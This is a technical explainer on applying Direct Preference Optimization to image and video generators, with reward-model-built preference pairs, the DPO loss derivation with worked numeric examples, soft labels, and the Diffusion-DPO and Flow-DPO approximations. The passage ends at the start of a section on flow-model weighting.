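# Direct Preference Optimization for image and video generators, using preference pairs built from a reward model

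## What is trained, and what the training needs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on comparisons between outputs. Each training example holds a prompt and two outputs for it, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Researchers devised the method for language models and later extended it to image and video generators. People can make the comparisons by hand, but for images and video they often come from a second network, the reward model, because it can score tens of thousands of outputs at little cost.

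### How the generators work

Most image and video generators fine-tuned with DPO are diffusion models or flow models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image or video remains. To train one, developers mix a real image x₀ with random noise ε in a known proportion and have the network predict ε from the mixture. In *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) write the mixture as √ᾱ·x₀ + √(1−ᾱ)·ε, where ᾱ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the proportion of noise increases. The denoising error is the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise. Ordinary training only reduces the average of this error over a huge set of captioned images or clips and over all noise levels.

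A flow model, usually a rectified flow, predicts a velocity instead of the noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) joins each image x₀ to a noise sample x₁ by a straight line, xₜ = (1−t)·x₀ + t·x₁, so that t = 0 is data and t = 1 is pure noise. The velocity along that line is x₁ − x₀. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the true velocity is −1.2. A network that predicts −1.0 has a denoising error of 0.2² = 0.04. Generation follows the line backwards, from noise to data. Starting at 0.5, a step of 0.25 against the true velocity gives 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the original pixel value.

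Generation takes a number of steps because the path from noise to image bends. Many lines from different images pass through the same noisy point, and the network learns their average velocity. If the path were perfectly straight, one step would be enough. The middle noise levels are the hard ones to learn, because at t = 1 the best guess about the data is its average, and at t = 0 the image has no noise left to remove. Esser and colleagues compared 61 ways of training such models, and the best was a rectified flow trained more often on the middle levels.

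A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the network takes as input along with the noisy image at every step. Video models do this in a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the clip in space and time, the network removes noise from the compressed version, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different output each time, which makes it possible to compare outputs for the same prompt.

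### Why captioned data does not aim at what people prefer

A low denoising error means that the network has learned what captioned images and clips look like, including bad ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, say the model then tends to reproduce the "average" web video, often with motion blur, a static scene or careless composition. Liu and colleagues, in *VideoDPO*, attribute the problem to training clips that are blurry, low in resolution or inconsistent from frame to frame, and to captions that do not match their clips. At web scale, filtering removes only some of these defects.

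Even with perfect filtering, the denoising error only trains the model to imitate every example. It has no term for which of two faithful outputs people prefer. For example, two images can both follow the instruction correctly while one has more plausible lighting or a more coherent layout (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Generation in the New Era*), and a caption does not record that difference.

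Supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the old objective but trains only on good examples, has had mixed results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, fine-tuned a video model on only the winners of their comparisons, and its total score on VBench (an automatic benchmark that combines 16 measures of video quality and agreement with the prompt) fell from 83.19 to 82.31. With DPO on both winners and losers, the score rose to 83.41 instead. In *VideoDPO*, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score of the generator VideoCrafter2 from 80.44 to 78.78, while DPO raised it to 81.93. For another generator, CogVideo, supervised fine-tuning raised the score from 79.30 to 79.64, and DPO raised it to 79.80. These results fit the idea that the losers carry information the winners alone lack, but they don't prove it, and several of the differences are fractions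 of a point.

### Preference pairs, reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two outputs, the winner (preferred) and the loser. A reward model is a network, usually trained on human comparisons, that scores an output for a given prompt. A typical example is VideoReward, from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. Liu and colleagues used 12 video generators to make clips from 16,000 prompts, then hired annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of clips. The annotators judged visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text separately, and VideoReward returns a score for each.

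Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the chance that output A beats output B to a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 2 and A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

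Rewards of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, because only the difference between the two rewards matters (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Comparisons under the same prompt therefore do not establish how scores compare across prompts. A clip of a dog that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a clip of a boat that scores 1, so both outputs in a pair have to come from the same prompt.

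Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted win probabilities match people's choices. Lai and colleagues show that when the annotator chose A, each update widens the score difference in proportion to one minus the predicted probability that A wins. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when A already scores 2 higher. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or scores about equally. The same is true of DPO, whose loss has the same form.

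Bradley-Terry simplifies preferences by putting every output on one scale. Some viewers care most about sharpness and others about movement, and a single score per output averages over these differences. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that conventional DPO assumes annotators share the same preferences, which tends to bias the trained model toward the majority's.

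### The reference model and the KL divergence

DPO begins with two identical copies of the generator. Training updates one copy and measures its changes against the other, the reference model, which stays frozen.

The usual measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference is the KL divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference, averaged over the trained model's outputs. If the reference produces walking dogs half the time and standing dogs the other half, and training changes the split to 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the split had stayed at 50 to 50, the divergence would be zero.

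*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, gives two reasons for the KL penalty, which limits how far the generator drifts from the reference model during preference training. First, a reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the generator's outputs differ too much from them. Second, without the penalty, the generator may collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs and lose its variety. A constant called beta sets the strength of the penalty. DPO builds the penalty into its loss, so no separate penalty term appears.

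### The procedure, with one prompt followed through it

The whole procedure runs in this order:

1. Collect prompts, preferably ones that resemble what users type.
2. Have the generator produce several outputs for each prompt, each from different starting noise.
3. Score every output with the reward model.
4. Pick a winner and a loser for each prompt.
5. Train the generator on these pairs with the DPO loss, against the frozen reference.
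6. Compare the trained generator with the original on other prompts, ideally with some judge besides the reward model that chose the pairs.
7. If it has improved, perhaps draw new outputs from it and go round again.

For *VideoDPO*, Liu and colleagues generated four videos for each of 10,000 prompts written by people. They scored the videos with a combined measure of visual quality, smoothness and agreement with the prompt, and paired the best of each four with the worst. They trained on four A100 GPUs for 3,000 steps with a batch size of eight, a little over two passes through the pairs. They evaluated the results with VBench and two models that predict human preference.

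One of their example prompts is "A dog enjoying a peaceful walk". The scores that follow are invented. The generator turns four samples of noise into four clips:

| Clip | What happens in it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The dog walks steadily along a path | 1.4 |
| B | The same, slightly blurred | 0.9 |
| C | The dog hardly moves | 0.3 |
| D | The dog grows a fifth leg halfway through | −0.6 |

Clip A becomes the winner and clip D the loser, and the other two are not used. A scores 2.0 higher than D, so under a Bradley-Terry reward model, the probability that a person would prefer A is 0.88. Even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated, about one in eight such labels would contradict a person's preference.

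During training, the program adds noise to both clips at a randomly chosen level, say t = 0.6. The generator in training and the frozen reference each predict the velocity for both clips, which gives four denoising errors. For each clip, the program subtracts the reference's error from the trained model's error, and the update pushes the difference for A down relative to the difference for D. After thousands of such updates on many prompts, the generator should more often turn fresh noise into clips like A when given the dog prompt. A second round would start with four new clips from the improved generator. Extra legs may be rare by then, and the worst clip may be one with a flickering background.

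A preference pair records which clip won but not why. If the winner also happens to have warmer light than the loser, the update pushes the generator toward warm light as well. Such coincidences average out across many prompts, but if the reward model regularly scores warm light higher, the generator will learn to favor it.

### A reward model in a method meant to do without one

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to train on preferences "without explicit reward modeling or reinforcement learning", so a procedure that uses a reward model in its third step seems to contradict that description.

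Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) was designed to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare outputs, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and the generator then repeatedly produces outputs while a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. DPO puts the comparisons directly into the generator's loss. The only label this loss requires is which of the two outputs was preferred, and either a person or a neural network can supply it.

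In the procedure above, the reward model labels the data by scoring each output once, before training starts, and no reinforcement learning runs against it. Liu and colleagues, in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used VideoReward this way even though they had human comparisons. They relabelled their training set to simulate human feedback, so that they could judge the competing training methods by the same reward function that had produced the labels. They took the idea from the original DPO paper.

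DPO was meant to remove both reinforcement learning and the reward model, but building preference pairs this way brings the reward model back. That gives up some simplicity, since somebody has to build or choose the reward model, and its mistakes pass into the labels. In exchange, developers can label fresh outputs from the generator they are training, at a scale that would be expensive with human annotators. The scorer can also be slow or combine several programs, because training never needs a gradient from it. A bare label records which of two outputs scored higher but not by how much, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one unless the training weights the pairs, as *VideoDPO* does.

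### From language models to video

DPO appeared in 2023 for language models. Late that year, Wallace and colleagues extended it to image diffusion models as Diffusion-DPO. Lai and colleagues describe the main obstacle, which is that calculating the probability of a finished image takes a great deal of compute. Esser and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to their rectified flow model, Stable Diffusion 3, in March 2024, so its use on flow models began earlier than the usual account has it. *VideoDPO* extended the method to video diffusion models in December 2024. In January 2025, *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* derived a version of the loss for flow models, Flow-DPO, and tested it on video.

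By 2026 DPO had become a standard part of post-training, the work that developers do on a generator after its main training run. Wu and colleagues read ten technical reports on leading image generators from April 2025 to April 2026 and found the same four stages in all of them: pre-training, continued training on cleaner data, supervised fine-tuning, and a last stage they label reinforcement learning. For that last stage, developers had settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores fresh groups of outputs during training. Not every developer favors DPO, however. *Lens* (2026), a report on a text-to-image model, describes DPO-style methods as relatively simple and stable compared with online reinforcement learning, but the model's developers chose reinforcement learning, with rewards based on written rubrics.

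## Deriving the DPO loss from constrained reward maximization

The derivation of the DPO loss starts from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to get high rewards without moving far from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, a short formula that gives each output's probability from its reward. DPO inverts the formula to express rewards in terms of probabilities, so fitting the preference comparisons trains the generator directly.

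### The objective and its optimum

Let c be a prompt, y an output for it (a whole image or clip) and r(c, y) the reward. The reference model generates y from c with probability π_ref(y|c), and the model in training does so with probability π(y|c). The objective is to find the π that maximizes

E[r(c, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the outputs that π generates. Beta is the price of each unit of KL divergence.

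If the model can set its probabilities for each prompt freely, it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. The KL divergence is itself an average over π's outputs, so the whole objective is the average of

r(c, y) − β · log[π(y|c) / π_ref(y|c)]

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimize, the average of log[π(y|c) / π_ref(y|c)] − r(c, y)/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

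log[π(y|c) / (π_ref(y|c) · exp(r(c, y)/β))]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Its values are positive, but over all outputs they add up to some number other than 1. Call that number Z(c) and divide by it:

π*(y|c) = π_ref(y|c) · exp(r(c, y)/β) / Z(c)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(c). Training cannot change Z(c), because it depends only on the reference model, the rewards and beta. That leaves the KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

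### An example with three outputs

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, with these reference probabilities and rewards:

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

At β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward) gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. These add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal probabilities.

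The reference model has an average reward of 0.70 and a KL divergence of zero, so its objective value is 0.70. The optimal model has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL divergence of 0.32, which gives an objective value of 1.03. A model that always generated C would have a reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so its objective value would be only 0.39.

B loses a little probability even though its reward is above the reference model's average, because an output gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z, which is 1.03 here.

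Halving beta doubles every exponent. Z becomes 13.64 and C's share rises to 0.801, because the penalty for moving away from the reference is now half as large.

### From the optimum to the loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging it gives the reward:

r(c, y) = β · log[π*(y|c) / π_ref(y|c)] + β · log Z(c)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Nobody can calculate the second for a real generator, because Z(c) is a sum over every image the model could produce for the prompt. But Z(c) is the same for any two outputs of one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l,

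r(c, y_w) − r(c, y_l) = β · log[π*(y_w|c) / π_ref(y_w|c)] − β · log[π*(y_l|c) / π_ref(y_l|c)]

The three outputs confirm this. At β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973 for C and log(0.179/0.5) = −1.027 for A. The difference is 2, which is the reward difference in the table. At β = 0.5, the log-ratios are 1.387 and −2.613 (from unrounded probabilities). Their difference is 4, and multiplying it by β again gives 2.

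Under the Bradley-Terry model, the winner's chance of winning is σ(r(c, y_w) − r(c, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. The equation above replaces the reward difference with log-ratios. The last step is to put the network in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π*, and adjust it until it makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(m)

m = β · log[π_θ(y_w|c) / π_ref(y_w|c)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|c) / π_ref(y_l|c)]

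and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The number m is the margin. When training begins, the two models are identical, so m is 0, the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the model reached the optimum for β = 1 in the example, the margin of C over A would be 2 and the loss on that pair 0.127.

The formula contains only four probabilities per pair, without the reward or Z. Language models can calculate these probabilities exactly, but diffusion models can't, so the diffusion version of the loss uses denoising errors instead.

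### What the loss classifies

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as a classification loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the item being classified is a pair of outputs, rather than a single output judged good or bad. The label is which of the two won, and the prediction is the difference between their rewards. A positive difference predicts a win for the output named first, and swapping the two outputs flips both the prediction and the label.

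Classifiers minimize a smooth substitute for the number of wrong predictions, because that number changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient. DPO uses the logistic loss, as logistic regression does. Tang and colleagues show that other substitutes produce other preference methods. The hinge loss used in support vector machines gives SLiC, and a squared loss gives IPO.

The classifier's accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. A positive margin means the winner's probability relative to the loser's has increased since training began, though the loser may still be more probable.

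### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Adding 5 to the reward of every output for one prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities, because they depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. It does not change the optimal distribution either, because it multiplies exp(r/β) and the normalizer Z(c) by the same factor, which cancels. Two reward functions are therefore equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt.

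DPO can therefore do without Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every output nonzero probability, every family of equivalent reward functions has exactly one member of the form β · log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(c) equals 1. Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore excludes no set of Bradley-Terry preferences. In the example at β = 1, the implicit rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, which are the original rewards minus 1.027. The amount subtracted varies between prompts, so implicit rewards, like reward-model scores, are comparable only within a prompt.

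### The gradient

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|c) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|c))

Training moves against this gradient. The part in parentheses raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, and σ(−m) sets the strength of the push. As in the training of a reward model, it equals the chance that the model currently gives to the wrong result:

| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) |
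|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

The weight reduces the gradient from pairs the model has already learned. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, so that all pairs were weighted equally, the language model could degenerate.

Beta appears twice in the gradient, inside the margin and as a multiplier in front. The multiplier complicates the usual advice that a smaller beta lets the model move further from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model at several values of beta, using plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference ended at 0.54 per token for β = 0.01 and at 0.83 for β = 0.002. At β = 0.0005 the model barely moved, because the gradients were too small. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient,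 which hides part of this effect. The optima in the three-output example assume that training has converged, but a run with a small beta may stop long before that.

### What the equivalence to reinforcement learning assumes

Minimizing the DPO loss leads to the same model as maximizing the KL-constrained reward if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the preference pairs cover the possible outputs, and the network can represent the optimum.

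The Bradley-Terry model fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of rewards reproduces those choices. It also fails if one output always beats another, because no finite difference in rewards gives a probability of 1.

Coverage matters because the loss only constrains outputs that appear in pairs. Suppose every pair in the example compares A with B. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when B is 1.63 times as probable as A. Probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 for A, B and C meet this condition, but so do 0.376, 0.614 and 0.010, which make C rare although it has the highest reward. During reinforcement learning, the model would occasionally generate C and receive its high reward. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves in general that offline methods such as DPO need pairs that cover everything the model might generate, while online reinforcement learning can work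 with partial coverage.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the optimal model to give the winner a higher probability than the loser. This condition fails at β = 3, where the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.382, 0.320 and 0.298, so A remains the most probable output although C's reward is 2 higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives when the condition fails. It is hard to see why, since the derivation never uses the condition.

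The log-ratios at β = 3 still give a reward difference of 2, and reinforcement learning with the same β would reach the same three probabilities. But if the reference model gives bad outputs much higher probability than good ones, either method will still produce mostly bad outputs when β is high.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The derivation lets the probability of every output vary freely. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible images, so changing one output's probability changes others too. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function the network can express, and that which function is closest depends on the number of pairs of each kind.

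Their example has three outputs, P, Q and R, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ) for P, exp(−θ) for Q and 1 for R. At the starting point, θ = 0, all three outputs are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ favors P at the expense of Q, which has the higher reward, so lowering θ raises the average reward.

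Now suppose that nearly all the pairs compare P with R. P's reward is higher by 1, so at β = 1 the model fits these pairs best at about θ = 1. The probabilities become 0.67 for P, 0.24 for R and only 0.09 for Q, the best output, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. Maximizing the KL-constrained reward directly would have put θ near −1, with Q at 0.67 and an average reward of 2.42. If most of the pairs had compared P with Q instead, DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction.

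The problem arises because the model cannot fit every comparison and the selection of comparisons it is trained to fit is unbalanced. When pairs are built from a reward model, the pairing rule determines that selection. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited pairs with accurate Bradley-Terry labels. Better coverage of the kind that *The Importance of Online Data* requires would not help either, because the reference model already generates all three outputs equally often.

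A generator with billions of weights is much more flexible than a model with one weight, and how often the problem matters at that scale is an open question. Gopalan and colleagues offer some evidence from language models. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the reward of each training output. Training Llama-3.1-8B with AuxDPO on general preference data raised its accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro from 25.4% to 39.3%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 27.1%. The result fits their diagnosis, but the corrections may also help by compensating for noisy labels.

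*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares reinforcement learning with DPO when either the reward model or the generator is too limited, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the generator cannot represent the optimum, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the generator can represent the optimum, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning because it learns directly from people's choices. DPO loses that advantage when the same reward model labels its pairs.

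### Hard and soft labels from a reward model

People's choices between the same two clips vary, but a reward model usually gives those clips the same scores every time. The simplest way to build a preference pair is to always label the higher-scoring clip the winner, which is called a hard label. Rafailov and colleagues used hard labels in one of their experiments, where they used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive of two movie reviews.

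A hard label discards the size of the score gap and also leaves the loss without a finite optimum. If the higher-scoring output is always labeled as preferred, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows. In the three-output example, hard labels on all three pairs would push C's probability toward 1 at any beta.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this weakness, in which the KL penalty restrains the model less as preferences approach certainty. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this result for pairs that share no outputs, and point out that beta can slow the drift but not change its endpoint. In practice, training stops after a set number of steps, so the learning rate and stopping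 point also help limit the drift.

A soft label keeps the probability. If p is the Bradley-Terry chance that the higher-scoring output wins, the loss becomes

L = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

Its slope with respect to the margin is σ(m) − p, which is zero when σ(m) = p. For a score gap of 2, p is 0.88 and the best margin is exactly 2:

| Margin | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a soft label, p = 0.88 |
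|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.495 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.954 |

With soft labels on all its pairs, the three-output example has its optimum at 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 again for β = 1.

Drawing the winner at random, so that the lower-scoring clip wins 12% of the time, has the same effect on average. But the program has to draw again each time it uses the pair, because a network large enough to memorize the pairs would otherwise learn that one output always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make the same point about human data, where a true preference of 80% looks like 100% if only one person has voted. Since the reward model has already produced both scores, calculating p directly requires no further scoring and adds no noise.

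Some losses that use the score gap have no finite optimum. Multiplying a pair's hard-label loss by a weight scales the gradient but doesn't change the optimal margin, which is still infinite. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines soft labels as estimates of the true preference probability, taken from repeated votes or a reward function. Its loss, as Kruzhilov lists it, multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label. This slows training on close calls, but a larger margin still lowers the loss. Conservative DPO, also on Kruzhilov's list, assumes the same error rate for all labels. At a rate of 10%, the optimal margin is about 2.2 for every pair, whatever its score gap.

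Fisch and colleagues drop the classification loss and minimize the squared difference between the margin and the score gap. The loss is again lowest when the margin equals the gap, and with full coverage the result maximizes the original KL-constrained objective even if preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry. The two losses differ most on pairs with large score gaps. Gaps of 8 and 10 give soft labels of 0.9997 and 0.99995, which are nearly impossible to tell apart in training, while the squared loss uses 8 and 10 themselves as targets. In tests on text summaries, this method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data, and a version with an added penalty for moving away from the reference did better when the data favored summaries of a certain length.

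Soft labels and the squared loss both depend on the scale of the scores. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has a roughly suitable scale, but many scorers do not. If a scorer's outputs all fall between 0 and 1, a large gap might be 0.2, and σ(0.2) is only 0.55. This can be fixed by dividing the gap by a constant s before calculating p, with s chosen so that the probabilities match how often people agree with the scorer. The choice of s also changes the penalty for moving away from the reference. By Kruzhilov's formula, DPO's β equals the KL coefficient divided by s, so at a fixed β, doubling s doubles the KL coefficient. With β = 1 and a score gap of 2, s = 1 gives a log-ratio difference of 2 between winner and loser, and s = 2 gives a difference of 1.

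## Adapting the loss to diffusion and flow models

An autoregressive image generator can compute the four probabilities in the DPO loss directly. It generates an image one token at a time, as a language model generates text, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. One pass through the network over a finished image computes all the token probabilities, so the original loss works without changes.

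A diffusion model reaches an image x₀ through a chain of noisier images, x_T, …, x₁, and many chains can end at the same image. The image's probability is the total probability of all these chains, which *PopAlign* (2024) describes as infeasible to compute. Deterministic samplers allow a direct calculation, but it requires solving a differential equation for every image and tracking how the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it. Lai and colleagues note that gradients backpropagated through a whole sampling run can vanish or explode.

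Diffusion-DPO replaces these probabilities with denoising errors by making four approximations. It applies a penalty to paths instead of images, minimizes an upper bound on the loss, uses noised images in place of generated ones, and gives every noise level the same weight.

### From paths to denoising errors

A single denoising step has a probability that is easy to compute. The network predicts the next, slightly cleaner image and the sampler adds a little fresh noise, so the result follows a Gaussian distribution around the prediction. The probability of a whole path from noise to image is the product of its steps. Diffusion-DPO therefore gives the reward to the path and measures the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over paths. The derivation then runs as before, with paths in place of outputs. Z(c) cancels again, and so does the starting noise, which both models draw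 from the same distribution. What remains is a sum over steps:

log[π_θ(path) / π_ref(path)] = Σₜ log[π_θ(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c) / π_ref(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, c)]

The approximation is in the penalty, which uses the KL divergence between sampling paths instead of the one between finished images. The path divergence is never smaller and is often larger, because it also counts differences in how two models produce the same images.

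A preference pair contains two finished images but not the paths that led to them, so the margin has to average the log-ratio over every path the model could have taken to each image. Lai and colleagues explain that this is impractical because there is generally no formula for sampling a path that must end at a given image, the distribution of such paths changes with every training update, and each path has 100 to 1,000 steps that both models have to evaluate for both images.

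Jensen's inequality lets training use single steps instead of whole paths. The margin is a sum over T steps, which equals the average of the single-step margins, each multiplied by T. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values, so moving the average outside the loss gives an upper bound. Training can minimize this bound with one random step per pair.

The bound can be loose. Suppose there are only two noise levels, and a pair has scaled margins of 3 and −1 at them. The average margin is 1, which gives a loss of 0.313, but the average of the two separate losses is 0.681. The original loss averages the margins first, so a large positive margin at one level can offset a negative margin at the other. The bound computes a separate loss at each level, so the gradient keeps working to raise the negative margin.

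The chosen step still requires a noisy image from a path the model might have taken. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the noising process, which mixes the finished image with random noise at the chosen level. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) and *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) both describe this substitution as an approximation. The first makes it after applying Jensen's inequality and the second before, with the same result. The substitution would be exact if the model reversed the noising process perfectly. A well-trained reference model nearly does so on images like its training data, but DPO then changes the model, and the loss has no term that keeps its denoising process matched to the noising process.

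With noised images, the Gaussian step probabilities reduce to squared errors. Let ε be the noise in the mixture, and define the error difference of an image as

d = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Let d be the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's. If both models add the same amount of noise at each step, the average log-ratio of their probabilities for a step is −wₜ · d, where wₜ is a positive weight that depends on the noise level. Lowering the trained model's denoising error therefore raises the probability it assigns to the step. The last approximation treats wₜ as a constant, as is common in ordinary diffusion training.

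With d_w for the winner and d_l for the loser, the Diffusion-DPO loss for one pair at one noise level is

L = −log σ(−(β/2) · (d_w − d_l))

For a model that predicts velocity, the loss has the same form, with v = x₁ − x₀ as the target:

d = ‖v − v_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖v − v_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖²

In the short form, beta includes both T and the constant weight. *Linear-DPO* (2026) and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) write the weight out separately. A beta of 500 in the short form is therefore not a penalty of 500 per unit of KL divergence, and it cannot be compared with the values of 0.1 or 1 used for language models.

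Lai and colleagues end their derivation with an even simpler version that drops the log-sigmoid and minimizes the weighted difference d_w − d_l. This removes the weight σ(−m) from the gradient and leaves the loss with no lower bound, because the loser's error can grow without limit. The log-sigmoid version is therefore safer to implement.

The effect of the approximations is hard to isolate. Jiang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters in the plane, labeled half the clusters as good and applied Diffusion-DPO. Even in this simple setting, the result differed from the ideal distribution, and long training made the model collapse onto a few clusters. Hard labels would cause some of that drift even with exact probabilities, so the experiment does not show which part of the method caused it.

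### One training step

The step below is for a flow model and follows the pseudo-code in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu and colleagues). The noise-prediction version in *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure but adds a safeguard.

1. Take a prompt c with its winner and loser, both in compressed form.
2. Draw a noise level t between 0 and 1 and one sample of noise x₁.
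3. Mix each output with the noise: xₜ = (1−t)·x₀ + t·x₁.
4. Run the trained model and the frozen reference on both mixtures, which gives four predicted velocities.
5. Compute the four squared errors. The winner's target is x₁ minus the winner, and the loser's is x₁ minus the loser.
6. Subtract the reference's error from the trained model's error for each output to get d_w and d_l.
7. Compute the logit −(β/2)·(d_w − d_l) and the loss −log σ(logit), and update the trained model.

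Both outputs get the same noise and timestep t. Lai and colleagues recommend sharing the noise because it reduces the variance of the comparison. With separate draws, one output might have the larger error only because its noise happened to be harder to predict.

Suppose beta is 500, the winner's error is 0.002 lower under the trained model than under the reference (d_w = −0.002), and the loser's is 0.001 higher (d_l = 0.001). Then d_w − d_l = −0.003, and the logit is −250 × (−0.003) = 0.75. The model gives the winner a probability of σ(0.75) = 0.679, and the loss is 0.387, down from 0.693 at the start of training. The gradient weight σ(−0.75) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.32. Beta is set this high so that very small changes in error can change the loss substantially. The loss depends only on the difference between d_w and d_l, so it can fall while both errors rise.

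Beta values are comparable only between programs that combine the errors in the same way, by summing or by averaging. A compressed image in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 64 × 64 positions with 4 channels, or 16,384 numbers. If the 0.003 above is an average over these numbers, the sum is about 49, and using the sum at β = 500 gives a logit of roughly 12,000 instead of 0.75. A program that sums the errors would need a beta of about 0.03 to get the same result. The pseudo-code from Liu and colleagues sums the squared errors, and their listed beta is 500. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages them and uses a beta of 2,000 without the factor of ½, which is equivalent to 4,000 in the form used here. Anyone who copies a beta from a paper has to check whether the code sums or averages the errors and whether it includes the ½.

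### Where the factor (1 − t)² comes from

Flow models usually add no noise between generation steps, so the Gaussian step probabilities in the derivation do not describe them directly. Liu and colleagues took the final diffusion loss and converted its noise errors into velocity errors.

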